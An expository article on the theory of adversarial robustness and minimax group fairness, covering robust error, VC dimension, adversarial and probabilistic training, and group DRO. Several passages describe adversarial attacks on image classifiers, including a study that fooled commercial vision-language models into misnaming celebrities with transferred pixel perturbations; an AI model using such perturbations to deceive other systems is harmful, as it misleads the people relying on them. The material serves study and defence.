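# Adversarial robustness of classifiers against infinite families of input perturbations

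## Perturbation sets and robust error

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or texts, into categories. It is adversarially robust if it correctly labels both an input and every altered version that an adversary could substitute for it. The set of permitted versions is usually infinite, for instance all images that differ from a photograph by some small amount. Nobody can check every member of such a set or add them all to the training data, so much of the field consists of methods for working around this problem.

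A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label h(x). With labels 0 and 1, h might report whether a medical scan shows an abnormality. Each input has a correct label y, and statisticians treat the pairs (x, y) as random draws from a data distribution D, which the learner never sees directly. The ordinary error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from y for a new pair drawn from D. A classifier that mislabels 3% of scans in the long run has an ordinary error of 0.03.

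A classifier with low ordinary error can still misclassify inputs that have been deliberately altered. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that would most increase a network's prediction error. They found barely perceptible changes that made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause an error in another network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

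The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would worsen the network's answer. They then moved every value in the harmful direction by .007, about one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. The picture looked the same, but the network labelled the panda a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

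Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A linear classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. For example, if the average weight size is 0.01, moving each of 100,000 inputs by ε = .007 raises the total by 7. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work on them.

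For a decade, critics could fairly question whether adversarial examples, such as a mislabelled panda, would harm anyone. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old attack methods against commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They had no access to the models' internals, so they computed the perturbations on public image encoders, usually changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. When asked to name the celebrity in an altered photograph, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong name succeeded less often, in 22% to 54% of cases.

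### The definition

The perturbation set of x, written U(x), is the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat choosing this set as the first step towards any guarantee. They are right to do so, because "robust" has no definite meaning until we specify which perturbations the classifier must withstand.

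The robust loss of h on a pair (x, y) is 1 if h gives any member of U(x) a label other than y, and 0 otherwise. The robust error is the average of this loss over the data distribution. In the notation of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*:

R_U(h; D) = E_(x,y)~D [ sup_{z ∈ U(x)} 1{h(z) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{h(z) ≠ y} equals 1 when h mislabels the altered input z, and 0 otherwise. The supremum, "sup", takes the largest value of that term over all z in U(x), so it equals 1 if h mislabels even one z, however rare. (Probabilistic robustness, a weaker notion, tolerates a small share of mislabelled members of U(x).) The expectation E averages over random draws of (x, y). The robust error is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one permitted alteration that h mislabels. Robust accuracy is 1 minus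 this number.

If U(x) contains only x, the robust error equals the ordinary error. If U(x) also contains other inputs, the robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error.

### From ten filters to a continuum

Suppose an adversary can apply one of ten fixed filters to a photograph x, such as a slight blur, a conversion to grey or a rotation by five degrees. The perturbation set U(x) then has at most eleven members, including the original photograph, so running the classifier on each member gives the exact robust loss at x.

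Perturbation sets become too large to check much faster with text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the adversary replace any of the words in a film review with similar words. The candidates for each word come from its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word meanings that keeps antonyms apart, and a language model removes the nonsensical ones. A text with 33 replaceable words and nine options for each, including the original, has 9^33 variants, or about 3 × 10^31. In IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the median review has 10^31 variants and the largest number for any review is 10^271. Although these sets are finite, checking every variant of one median review at a billion per second would take some 300 trillion years.

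If a spammer can append text of any finite length to an e-mail, the set of possible additions is countably infinite. One could list them all in order of length, starting with single characters and then pairs, but the list would never end.

For images researchers mostly use balls, and a ball is larger still. Treat an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let v = z − x be the list of differences between an altered image z and the original. A norm measures the size of v, and two norms dominate the literature:

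- the l-infinity norm, ‖v‖∞ = max |v_i|, is the largest change to any single number;
- the l2 norm, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_n²), is ordinary straight-line distance.

The ball of radius ε around x contains every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) gives the l-infinity ball as the standard choice for image classification. In this ball, the adversary may change every pixel value at once, each by up to ε. In an l2 ball, the squares of all the changes must sum to at most ε².

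A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l-infinity norm of 0.031 and an l2 norm of 1.74. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation with a norm of 1 on both measures. The l2 ball of radius 1.74 around the original image therefore contains both altered images, while the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 contains only the first.

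Either ball contains uncountably many points. Image files store each number at one of 256 levels, so strictly speaking the set of possible images is finite. But a radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each of the 3,072 numbers, or up to about 10^3780 images, which is too many to check one by one. Treating the ball as continuous at least allows the use of calculus.

### A worked example

Suppose the inputs are real numbers and h is a threshold classifier that gives label 1 to every number from 5 upwards and label 0 to the rest. In a sample of five points, 2 and 4 have label 0, while 4.5, 7 and 9 have label 1. The classifier gets only 4.5 wrong, so its ordinary error on the sample is 0.2.

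The adversary can now move each point by up to r, so U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r. At r = 1.5, the interval around 4 runs from 2.5 to 5.5 and crosses the threshold, which adds a second mistake. The point 7 becomes a mistake once r exceeds 2, the point 2 when r reaches 3, and the point 9 once r exceeds 4. The table also includes a second classifier with its threshold at 4.25.

| Radius r | Robust error, threshold at 5 | Robust error, threshold at 4.25 |
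|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary error) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The rival classifier labels all five points correctly, but at radius 0.5 it has twice the robust error because both 4 and 4.5 lie within 0.5 of its threshold. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore may not have the lowest robust error.

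Each interval contains infinitely many numbers, but it was enough to check x + r for a point with label 0 and x − r for a point with label 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same step in a proof about any classifier that compares a score with a threshold. Only the highest score in U(x) matters for an example with label 0, and only the lowest for one with label 1. On the line, those extremes are at the ends of the interval, but they are hard to find for a neural network with thousands of inputs.

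The table gives robust error on the training sample, which is the average robust loss over those examples. A learner wants to do well on new data, so it needs a low robust error, which is the average over D. The two averages can rank classifiers differently. Suppose new inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at exactly 4.25. At radius 0.5, the threshold at 4.25 is vulnerable on inputs between 3.75 and 4.75, which are a tenth of the total. The threshold at 5 fails on inputs between 4.25 and 5.5, which are an eighth. The threshold at 4.25 therefore has the lower robust error, although the threshold at 5 did better on the five training points.

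Five points are very few, but the problem also occurs at realistic scale. Montasser and colleagues cite experiments by Schmidt and co-workers in which robust error differed greatly between training data and new data, even where the ordinary errors were similar.

### What the definition takes for granted

The robust loss compares h(z) with y, the label of the original x. This makes sense only if the correct label is the same throughout U(x). That condition fails in the example just given, because 4 has label 0 and 4.4 has label 1, and the two are less than half a unit apart. The threshold at 4.25 classifies every number on the line correctly but still has a robust error of 0.1. A robust error above zero can therefore result from the perturbation set rather than the classifier.

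Researchers try to choose perturbation sets that leave the correct label unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that if the classes are well separated, a sensible classifier should not respond to a perturbation when every change is too small for the sensor or file format to register. Jia and colleagues started from a substitution scheme that human judges had found to preserve labels. For larger balls around photographs, the assumption that the label stays the same rests on the claim that the altered images look the same to a person. An l-infinity ball is a crude proxy for this similarity, and Mądry and colleagues name richer measures of perceptual similarity as a direction for future research.

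The definition also assumes that the learner knows U, but a real adversary need not stay within it. When Zhang and colleagues found that models were harder to fool about pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, they raised the radius from 8/255 to 32/255. A guarantee for the smaller ball would not have covered these larger perturbations. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, devotes a chapter to the harder problem in which the learner knows U only through a procedure that attacks its classifiers.

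Finally, the learner trains on clean, independent draws from D. The adversary perturbs only the inputs that the trained classifier has to label. Learning from a poisoned training set is a different problem.

### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

On some data, no classifier does well, so theorists judge a learner against a hypothesis class H. This is a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all thresholds on the line or all neural networks with a given architecture. The learner succeeds if its robust error on new data comes close to that of the best classifier in H.

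Both of these classes are infinite, so counting their members doesn't show how rich they are. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures richness by the labellings a class can produce. H shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every labelling of those inputs with 0s and 1s, some member of H produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

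Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that thresholds have VC dimension 1. A threshold below a point gives it label 1 and a threshold above it gives it label 0, so the class shatters any single point. With two points a < b, no threshold can give label 1 to a and label 0 to b, because the label never drops as the input increases. Intervals, which give label 1 to the numbers between two endpoints and 0 to all others, have VC dimension 2. They shatter any two points, as lecture notes from the University of Delaware observe, but they cannot shatter three, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

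A small VC dimension limits the number of labellings a class can produce, even when the class is infinite. Twenty points have 2^20 possible labellings, a little over a million, but thresholds produce only 21 of them. This limit is why VC dimension matters for learning. For ordinary error, a class is learnable from a finite sample under any distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and choosing the member with the fewest mistakes on the sample is enough to learn it. Robust error might behave differently, because d depends only on H, not on U.

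### Training, attacking and certifying

Work on robustness divides into three tasks, and Mądry and colleagues put two of them into one formula. Let θ stand for a network's adjustable parameters, δ for a permitted change to the input, and L for a graded measure of how wrong the output is. The aim is then

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the network fixed and searches for the perturbation of a given input that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, training searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Adversarial training combines the two by running an attack at every step and training on the perturbed inputs it finds.

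A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at x, because anyone can check the adversarial example. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the search may have missed the worst member of U(x) and a better search may still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Certifying means proving, for a given input, that no member of U(x) changes the label. Jia and colleagues compute a range that contains every loss the adversary could cause, and perhaps some that no substitution can produce. If even the highest loss in the range corresponds to a correct label, the classifier is robust on that input. If not, the classifier may still be robust there and the range too wide, so the share of inputs that are correctly labelled and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

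Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 test images, including those the classifier mislabelled without any perturbation, and the classifier is certified robust on 45 others. Its robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 60%. Only a stronger attack or a tighter proof can determine whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 15.

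## Robustness to every perturbation and to almost every perturbation

A finite set of perturbations always has a worst member, but an infinite set may not. Suppose a spam filter's graded loss is 1 − 1/n when a spammer appends n characters to an e-mail. Each extra character raises the loss, but no finite number of characters brings it to 1. The loss therefore has a supremum of 1 but no maximum, which is why definitions of robustness use "sup".

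The robust loss avoids this problem because any set of 0s and 1s has a largest value. The problem does arise with the graded losses used in training and with distances. For example, the classifier with its threshold at 5 gives the input 5 label 1, so an adversary must move the input 7 by more than 2 to cause a mistake. Every distance above 2 is enough, so there is no smallest such distance.

The loss always has a maximum over U(x) if U(x) is compact and the loss is continuous. In a space with finitely many dimensions, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary. A closed ball is compact, but an open ball leaves out the points at distance exactly ε, so a loss that grows with distance from x has no maximum on it. Standard networks are continuous functions of their input, so a worst perturbation exists in a closed ball, even if it is hard to find. Hanneke and Shaeiri do not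 need continuity because their scores are averages of finitely many votes, so each score takes only finitely many values and reaches its highest one.

### When the robust error is undefined

The robust error is a probability, and only measurable sets have probabilities. These are usually the Borel sets, formed from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. For a given correct label, let A be the set of inputs that h mislabels. The adversary succeeds at x if U(x) contains a point of A, so the set of all such x must be measurable.

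With ten filters, this set is a union of finitely many measurable sets, so it is measurable. With a ball, the supremum runs over uncountably many perturbations, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) explains that the result may not be measurable. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) cites a construction by Pydi and Jog that gives, for every radius in two or more dimensions, a Borel set A for which the worst-case loss is not Borel measurable. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) notes that this problem does not arise with open balls, because any union of open balls is open.

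Hanneke and Shaeiri rule the problem out by assuming that, for every measurable set A, the inputs that the adversary can move into A also form a measurable set. Otherwise the probability that the adversary succeeds would be undefined for some classifiers. Closed balls meet this requirement if "measurable" means universally measurable, but not if it means Borel. Every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends to the larger family of universally measurable sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri also assume that the highest and lowest scores over U(x) are measurable functions of the training sample and the input, since their proof averages over random samples. A finite VC dimension does not guarantee this measurability.

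These assumptions matter for theorems about arbitrary classifiers and perturbation sets, but they are not a problem for a continuous network that compares a score with a threshold, because its errors form a closed set for one label and an open set for the other. The same is true of the inputs that an adversary can turn into errors using perturbations from a closed ball.

### Tolerating some failures

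Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, relax the robust loss. They choose a probability distribution μ over U(x), such as the uniform one, and a tolerance ρ. The loss is 1 only if h mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the perturbations drawn from μ:

1{ P_(z~μ) [ h(z) ≠ y ] > ρ }

The average of this loss over D is the probabilistic robust error. In the earlier five-point example, the threshold at 5 had a robust error of 0.4 at radius 1.5 because it failed on 4 and 4.5. The threshold mislabels only the last sixth of the interval around 4, so that point passes under a uniform distribution with ρ = 0.2. The point 4.5 still fails because the threshold mislabels the two thirds of its interval that lie below 5. The error therefore falls to 0.2.

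The result depends on μ. If half of the draws landed on the two ends of the interval, split equally between them, the failure rate at 4 would be a third and the point would fail again. The true distribution may be unknown in practice, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk for that case.

Setting ρ to 0 does not restore full robustness. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) point out in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* that a classifier can fail on a countably infinite set of perturbations of every input and still have zero probabilistic error, because a continuous distribution gives any countable set probability zero. Suppose the perturbations of each input form an interval, the correct label is always 0, and h labels rational numbers 1 and all other numbers 0. Each interval contains infinitely many rational numbers, so the robust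 error is 1. A uniform draw from an interval is rational with probability zero, so the probabilistic error at ρ = 0 is 0. Yet computers store only rational numbers, so h would mislabel every input a computer could give it.

The gap is usually smaller than that. At radius 3, the interval around 2 runs from −1 to 5, and the threshold classifier mislabels only the endpoint 5. It therefore fails the test for full robustness but passes the test with ρ = 0. At any larger radius, the errors cover an interval of positive length, so the classifier fails both tests.

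### Why a small tolerance costs little accuracy

Robey and colleagues work out the cost of robustness for two classes that each form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in n dimensions, with an l2 ball as the perturbation set. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary. To withstand every perturbation of x, this boundary must be at least ε away. To withstand all but a fraction ρ, it may be closer and cut off a cap that contains a fraction ρ of the ball. In high dimensions the required distance is roughly

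v_ρ ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers and ρ = 0.01, the distance is 4% of ε. For ρ of one in a million it is still only 9%. For any fixed ρ above zero, the cost in accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, in proportion to 1/√n. At ρ = 0 it does not vanish.

For the same geometric reason, this tolerance gives little protection against an adversary who searches for a harmful perturbation. An adversary who knows where the boundary is can move straight towards it, while a random perturbation runs almost parallel to it. In the earlier linear example, 100,000 small changes in the harmful direction raised the total by 7. The same changes with random signs typically move it by about 0.02.

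### Learning with a tolerance

A tolerance can also reduce the number of training examples needed for some hypothesis classes. For any threshold ρ₀ below one half, Robey and colleagues construct such a class. They take m inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap, where m is slightly more than log₂(1/ρ₀). The class has one classifier for each string of m bits. Each classifier assigns label 1 everywhere except in a sliver of each ball whose bit is 1. Each sliver is small enough to fall within a tolerance of ρ₀.

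At ρ = 0 the slivers count, and for every possible combination of the m balls, some classifier fails on exactly that combination. Estimating the best achievable error to within α then takes on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀)/α² examples. For any ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, the slivers make no difference, and the estimate takes on the order of 1/α² examples, as in ordinary learning. If ρ₀ is one in a million, the bound at ρ = 0 is about 20 times larger.

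This result concerns specially built classes, a different one for each ρ₀, and learners that rely on minimizing training error. Hanneke and Shaeiri have since proved that a learner that combines several classifiers needs no more examples for full robustness than for ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor. The extra examples in the construction are therefore due to the learning method and are not inherent to full robustness.

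Many practical methods are proper, meaning that they output a member of the hypothesis class. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2023), Raman, Subedi and Tewari show that a tolerance does not always make proper learning possible. For every ρ below 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn, even when perturbations are distributed uniformly over ordinary balls. Their proof also uses slivers, but adds to each ball a region of probability exactly ρ on which every classifier fails. This uses up the whole tolerance, so failing on one more sliver again raises the loss from 0 to 1.

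The cause is the sudden jump in the loss at ρ, and Raman and colleagues get positive results by smoothing it. One of their losses is the failure rate divided by ρ, capped at 1, so a classifier that fails on half the permitted fraction of perturbations has a loss of one half. For any loss with a bounded slope, choosing the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training sample works for every class of finite VC dimension.

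Proper learning also becomes possible if a learner with tolerance ρ is compared with the best classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ*. The required sample size grows roughly with d/(ρ − ρ*)². Raman and colleagues also consider robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training examples. With enough data, that classifier's probabilistic error is at most slightly above the lowest full robust error in the class. This guarantee holds for any fixed distribution over perturbations, even if the learner doesn't know the distribution.

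### Random noise and a searching adversary

Robey and colleagues tested the relaxation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories. They used the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 as the perturbation set, with a uniform distribution over it. Their training method draws 20 random perturbations of each image and concentrates on those with the highest losses. The table compares this method with ordinary and adversarial training.

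| Training method | Correct without perturbation | Correct under a search attack | Correct on at least 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The probabilistic method does best on random noise and loses almost no ordinary accuracy, but it fails as badly as ordinary training against the search attack. The last column is an estimate from 100 random draws per image, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% would pass this 1% test about 40% of the time.

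*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models and ranked them differently. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training passed the 1% test on 98.0% of images and Robey's method on 92.6%. But these percentages cover only images that the model labels correctly before any perturbation, whereas Robey and colleagues counted all images. Multiplying by each model's accuracy on unperturbed images gives about 82% of all images for adversarial training and 83% for Robey's method. Training on a single random perturbation per image, which takes the least computation of these methods, reaches 89%.

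Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that separate methods for random noise may have little practical use, since adversarial training also improves robustness to noise. The converted figures weaken that case if the goal is to classify as many of all images correctly as possible. Their results on search attacks favor adversarial training more clearly. Robey's method kept 33% accuracy against one attack and 0% against a stronger one, while adversarial training kept 46% against the strongest set of attacks. A hybrid method from 2025 trains on adversarial examples that lie in large regions of error. It kept 44% and had slightly higher ordinary accuracy than standard adversarial training, but each pass through the data took about five times as long.

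### Whether rare failures matter

The argument for allowing a tolerance is that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case methods. Robey and colleagues cite control theory and the analysis of algorithms, where researchers have long replaced worst-case guarantees with guarantees that hold with high probability. The argument suits sensor noise, because a camera's noise does not depend on the classifier's weaknesses. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) offers a measure for this setting that uses only the network's outputs and suggests a bound, with high probability, on the mean squared error under a given amount of noise.

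Even when the perturbations are random noise, a classifier with a low failure rate may fail often if it processes many inputs. If a camera takes 30 frames a second and the classifier fails on 1% of noise patterns, it mislabels a frame about every three seconds. Whether that is harmless depends on what the system does with one wrong frame.

An adversary searches for perturbations that make the classifier fail. The attacker who fits the relaxed definition, whom Raman and colleagues call "lazy", instead draws one perturbation at random and submits it. If 1% of perturbations succeed and an attacker can test his draws before submitting one, 100 draws give him a 63% chance of finding a success and 500 give him 99%. An attacker who can compute which changes raise the loss needs far fewer attempts, as the 0.71% in the table shows.

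Defenders of the tolerance can reply that full robustness lowers accuracy too much. In the same table, the adversarially trained network mislabels 16 of every 100 unperturbed images, while the probabilistic one mislabels 6. When all mistakes are equally bad, the probabilistic network does better overall if fewer than about 17% of inputs come from an attacker. If a mistake on an attacked input does ten times the harm, that figure falls to about 2%. The reply is strong for a photo-sorting program but weak for a spam filter, because much of a spam filter's input comes from people trying to get past it.

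Some attackers have only partial control over the perturbation. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a road sign chooses the pattern but not the light or the camera angle. The 2022 paper by Raman and colleagues covers such cases by letting the adversary choose a distribution from a given set, from which the perturbation is then drawn at random. If the set contains only one distribution, this is probabilistic robustness. If it contains, for every perturbation, a distribution that always produces that perturbation, the adversary has full control and the definition becomes full robustness.

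## Why fairness across subpopulations reduces to finitely many cases

An adversary who picks a distribution from an infinite set also appears in research on fairness. For example, a hospital may train a classifier on one mix of younger and older patients and use it on another. There are infinitely many possible mixes, but if the list of groups is finite and fixed, checking the classifier once on each group covers every mix.

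The group loss L_g(h) is the average loss of a classifier h on group g. If h mislabels 12% of older patients, its group loss for them is 0.12. The goal of minimax group fairness is to make the largest group loss as small as possible:

min over h of max over g of L_g(h)

Requiring equal error rates, a common alternative, can harm one group without helping another, as Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness*. Suppose the best possible loss for the worst-off group is 0.2, and a classifier that achieves it has a loss of 0.1 on everyone else. A classifier with equal losses has a loss of at least 0.2 on both groups, so it raises the second group's loss without lowering the first's.

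### The mixture argument

Suppose a population contains k groups with shares q_1, …, q_k, which add up to 1. The loss of h on this population is

q_1 L_1(h) + q_2 L_2(h) + … + q_k L_k(h)

The overall loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the whole population belongs to that group. With group losses of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30 and shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall loss is 0.121, and no change in the shares can raise it above 0.30. The worst of infinitely many mixtures is therefore always a single group, and with k groups, comparing k losses is enough to find it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive this from linear programming. A linear function on the set of mixtures has its maximum at a corner, and each corner is one group.

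The argument works for any average, not just a loss. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, take a classifier that gives a positive outcome to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall positive rate is

0.8(1 − π) + 0.4π = 0.8 − 0.4π

The rate falls linearly from 0.8 at π = 0 to 0.4 at π = 1, so it can differ between two populations by at most 0.4. Fairness researchers call this difference between the two groups' rates the demographic parity gap.

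The line is straight only because Taturyan and colleagues assume that changing π leaves the distribution of inputs and labels within each group unchanged. If the older patients at a new hospital are sicker than those in the training data, the loss for their group changes and the old checks no longer apply. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests such a shift on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When the mix of species within the smallest group changed, most training methods became notably less accurate on their worst group.

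### What else the reduction needs

Group membership must be fixed before the classifier is trained. A 70-year-old patient belongs to the older group whichever classifier h the hospital trains, so L_g averages over the same people for every h. If the groups could depend on h, someone could define a group as everyone h mislabels, and every imperfect classifier would have a loss of 1 on that group.

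The learner also needs examples from each group. Diana and colleagues bound the difference between a group's loss in the sample and its true loss by a term of order √((d log n_g + log(1/δ))/n_g), where n_g is the number of examples from the group, d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The smallest group therefore limits the guarantee. The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images, but only 56 show waterbirds on land. Even for a single fixed classifier with a true accuracy of 80% on that group, an estimate from 56 images is typically off by about five percentage points.

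If the classifier may use group membership when it makes a prediction, the problem becomes simpler still. The hospital can train one classifier for younger patients and another for older ones, and each minimises its own group's loss. Diana and colleagues note two limits to this solution. The groups must not overlap, or some people would have two classifiers with possibly different answers. The classifier must also take membership as an input, which is illegal in some areas of credit and insurance. (Individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people, has no list of groups to split in this way.)

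### A game between a learner and a regulator

When one classifier has to serve every group, lowering one group's loss may raise another's. Suppose a learner can choose between two classifiers:

| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The worst group loss is 0.5 with A and 0.4 with B, but using A for a random third of inputs and B for the rest gives both groups an expected loss of 0.3. Diana and colleagues therefore allow randomised classifiers and find a good one by simulating a game. In each round, a regulator puts weights on the groups, and the learner picks the classifier h with the lowest weighted loss. The regulator then multiplies the weight of each group g by exp(η L_g(h)), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, so groups with high losses gain weight for the next round.

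In the example, the weights on groups 1 and 2 start at 0.8 and 0.2, with η = 1. The learner picks A, and the weight on group 2 rises to 0.27. After three more rounds of A, that weight reaches 0.55 and the learner switches to B, which lowers it again. In the long run, the learner picks A in about a third of the rounds. For each input, the final classifier uses the classifier from a round drawn at random.

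The guarantee depends on the regulator's regret. This is the difference between the average loss of the worst single group over all rounds and the average weighted loss that the regulator's choices produced. For k groups and T rounds, Diana and colleagues use a standard bound on it:

regret ≤ √(ln k / 2T)

Let V be the best achievable worst-group loss. Some classifier, perhaps a randomised one, has a loss of at most V on every group, so its weighted loss is at most V for any weights. In each round the learner picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss, so that loss is also at most V. Adding the regret bounds the final classifier's worst-group loss by V + √(ln k / 2T).

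With k groups, the game needs ln k / (2ε²) rounds to come within ε of V. In this section, ε is a margin of error, not a radius. For ε = 0.01, that is about 11,500 rounds with ten groups and 34,500 with a thousand. Multiplying the number of groups by a hundred therefore only triples the number of rounds, although each round must still compute every group's loss. The bound is infinite when there are infinitely many groups.

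The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best classifier for the weighted data in every round. This is realistic for least-squares regression, which is convex. There is no efficient general method for minimizing the number of classification errors, so Diana and colleagues used heuristics in their classification experiments, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Group weights in neural networks

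Sagawa and colleagues adapted the game to neural networks under the name group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Each round takes a small training step on the weighted loss instead of minimising it fully. They compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare in the data. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, first for networks trained with standard settings and then for networks whose training stopped early.

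| Dataset | Ordinary, standard | Group DRO, standard | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on only one dataset. Large networks can fit almost every training example, so the training loss is close to zero on every group and changing the group weights makes little difference. Stopping training early leaves some training errors, and the group weights then determine which groups they occur in.

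Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one total combination fits all the labels exactly. Changing the weights on the examples therefore changes the path training takes but not the solution it reaches. The proof extends to very wide neural networks trained with squared loss, if the example weights converge to positive values. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse.

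Simpler methods did nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded training examples until all groups were the same size. This method averaged 78.8% worst-group accuracy over four datasets, against 80.5% for group DRO, and ran seven times faster. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, and the balanced data did slightly better when averaged over the other three datasets. Even ordinary training reached 85.5% on Waterbirds when Idrissi and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Without group labels in the held-out data, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Much of the benefit of knowing the groups therefore comes from using them to choose between trained models rather than from the game.

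Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that model selection became unreliable when a group was also rare in the held-out data. Methods that first identify which image features a network relies on generally did better than group DRO. The most consistent of these adds altered images to the training data to break the link between a misleading feature and the label.

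Recent methods relax the requirement for known groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 72.57% on five tabular datasets using estimated groups, slightly above the 71.79% that group DRO reached with the true groups. The new method reached 73.66% with the true groups, about one percentage point higher than with estimated ones.

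In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) group mathematics problems by how often a language model has recently solved them. Giving more weight to hard groups raised the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts by an average of 10.6% relative to the baseline. This is good evidence for this way of directing training, but because problems change groups as the model improves, it does not guarantee a low loss on any fixed set of problems.

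### What each extra group costs in data

In multi-distribution learning, the learner can draw examples from k distributions and must find one classifier whose worst error over them is within ε of the best possible in a class of VC dimension d. Theorists study how many examples this requires. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) collects the best known sample sizes, which the table gives without constants and logarithmic factors.

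| | All samples drawn at once | Later samples depend on earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Some classifier in the class makes no errors | dk/ε | (d + k)/ε |
| No such assumption | dk/ε² | (d + k)/ε² |

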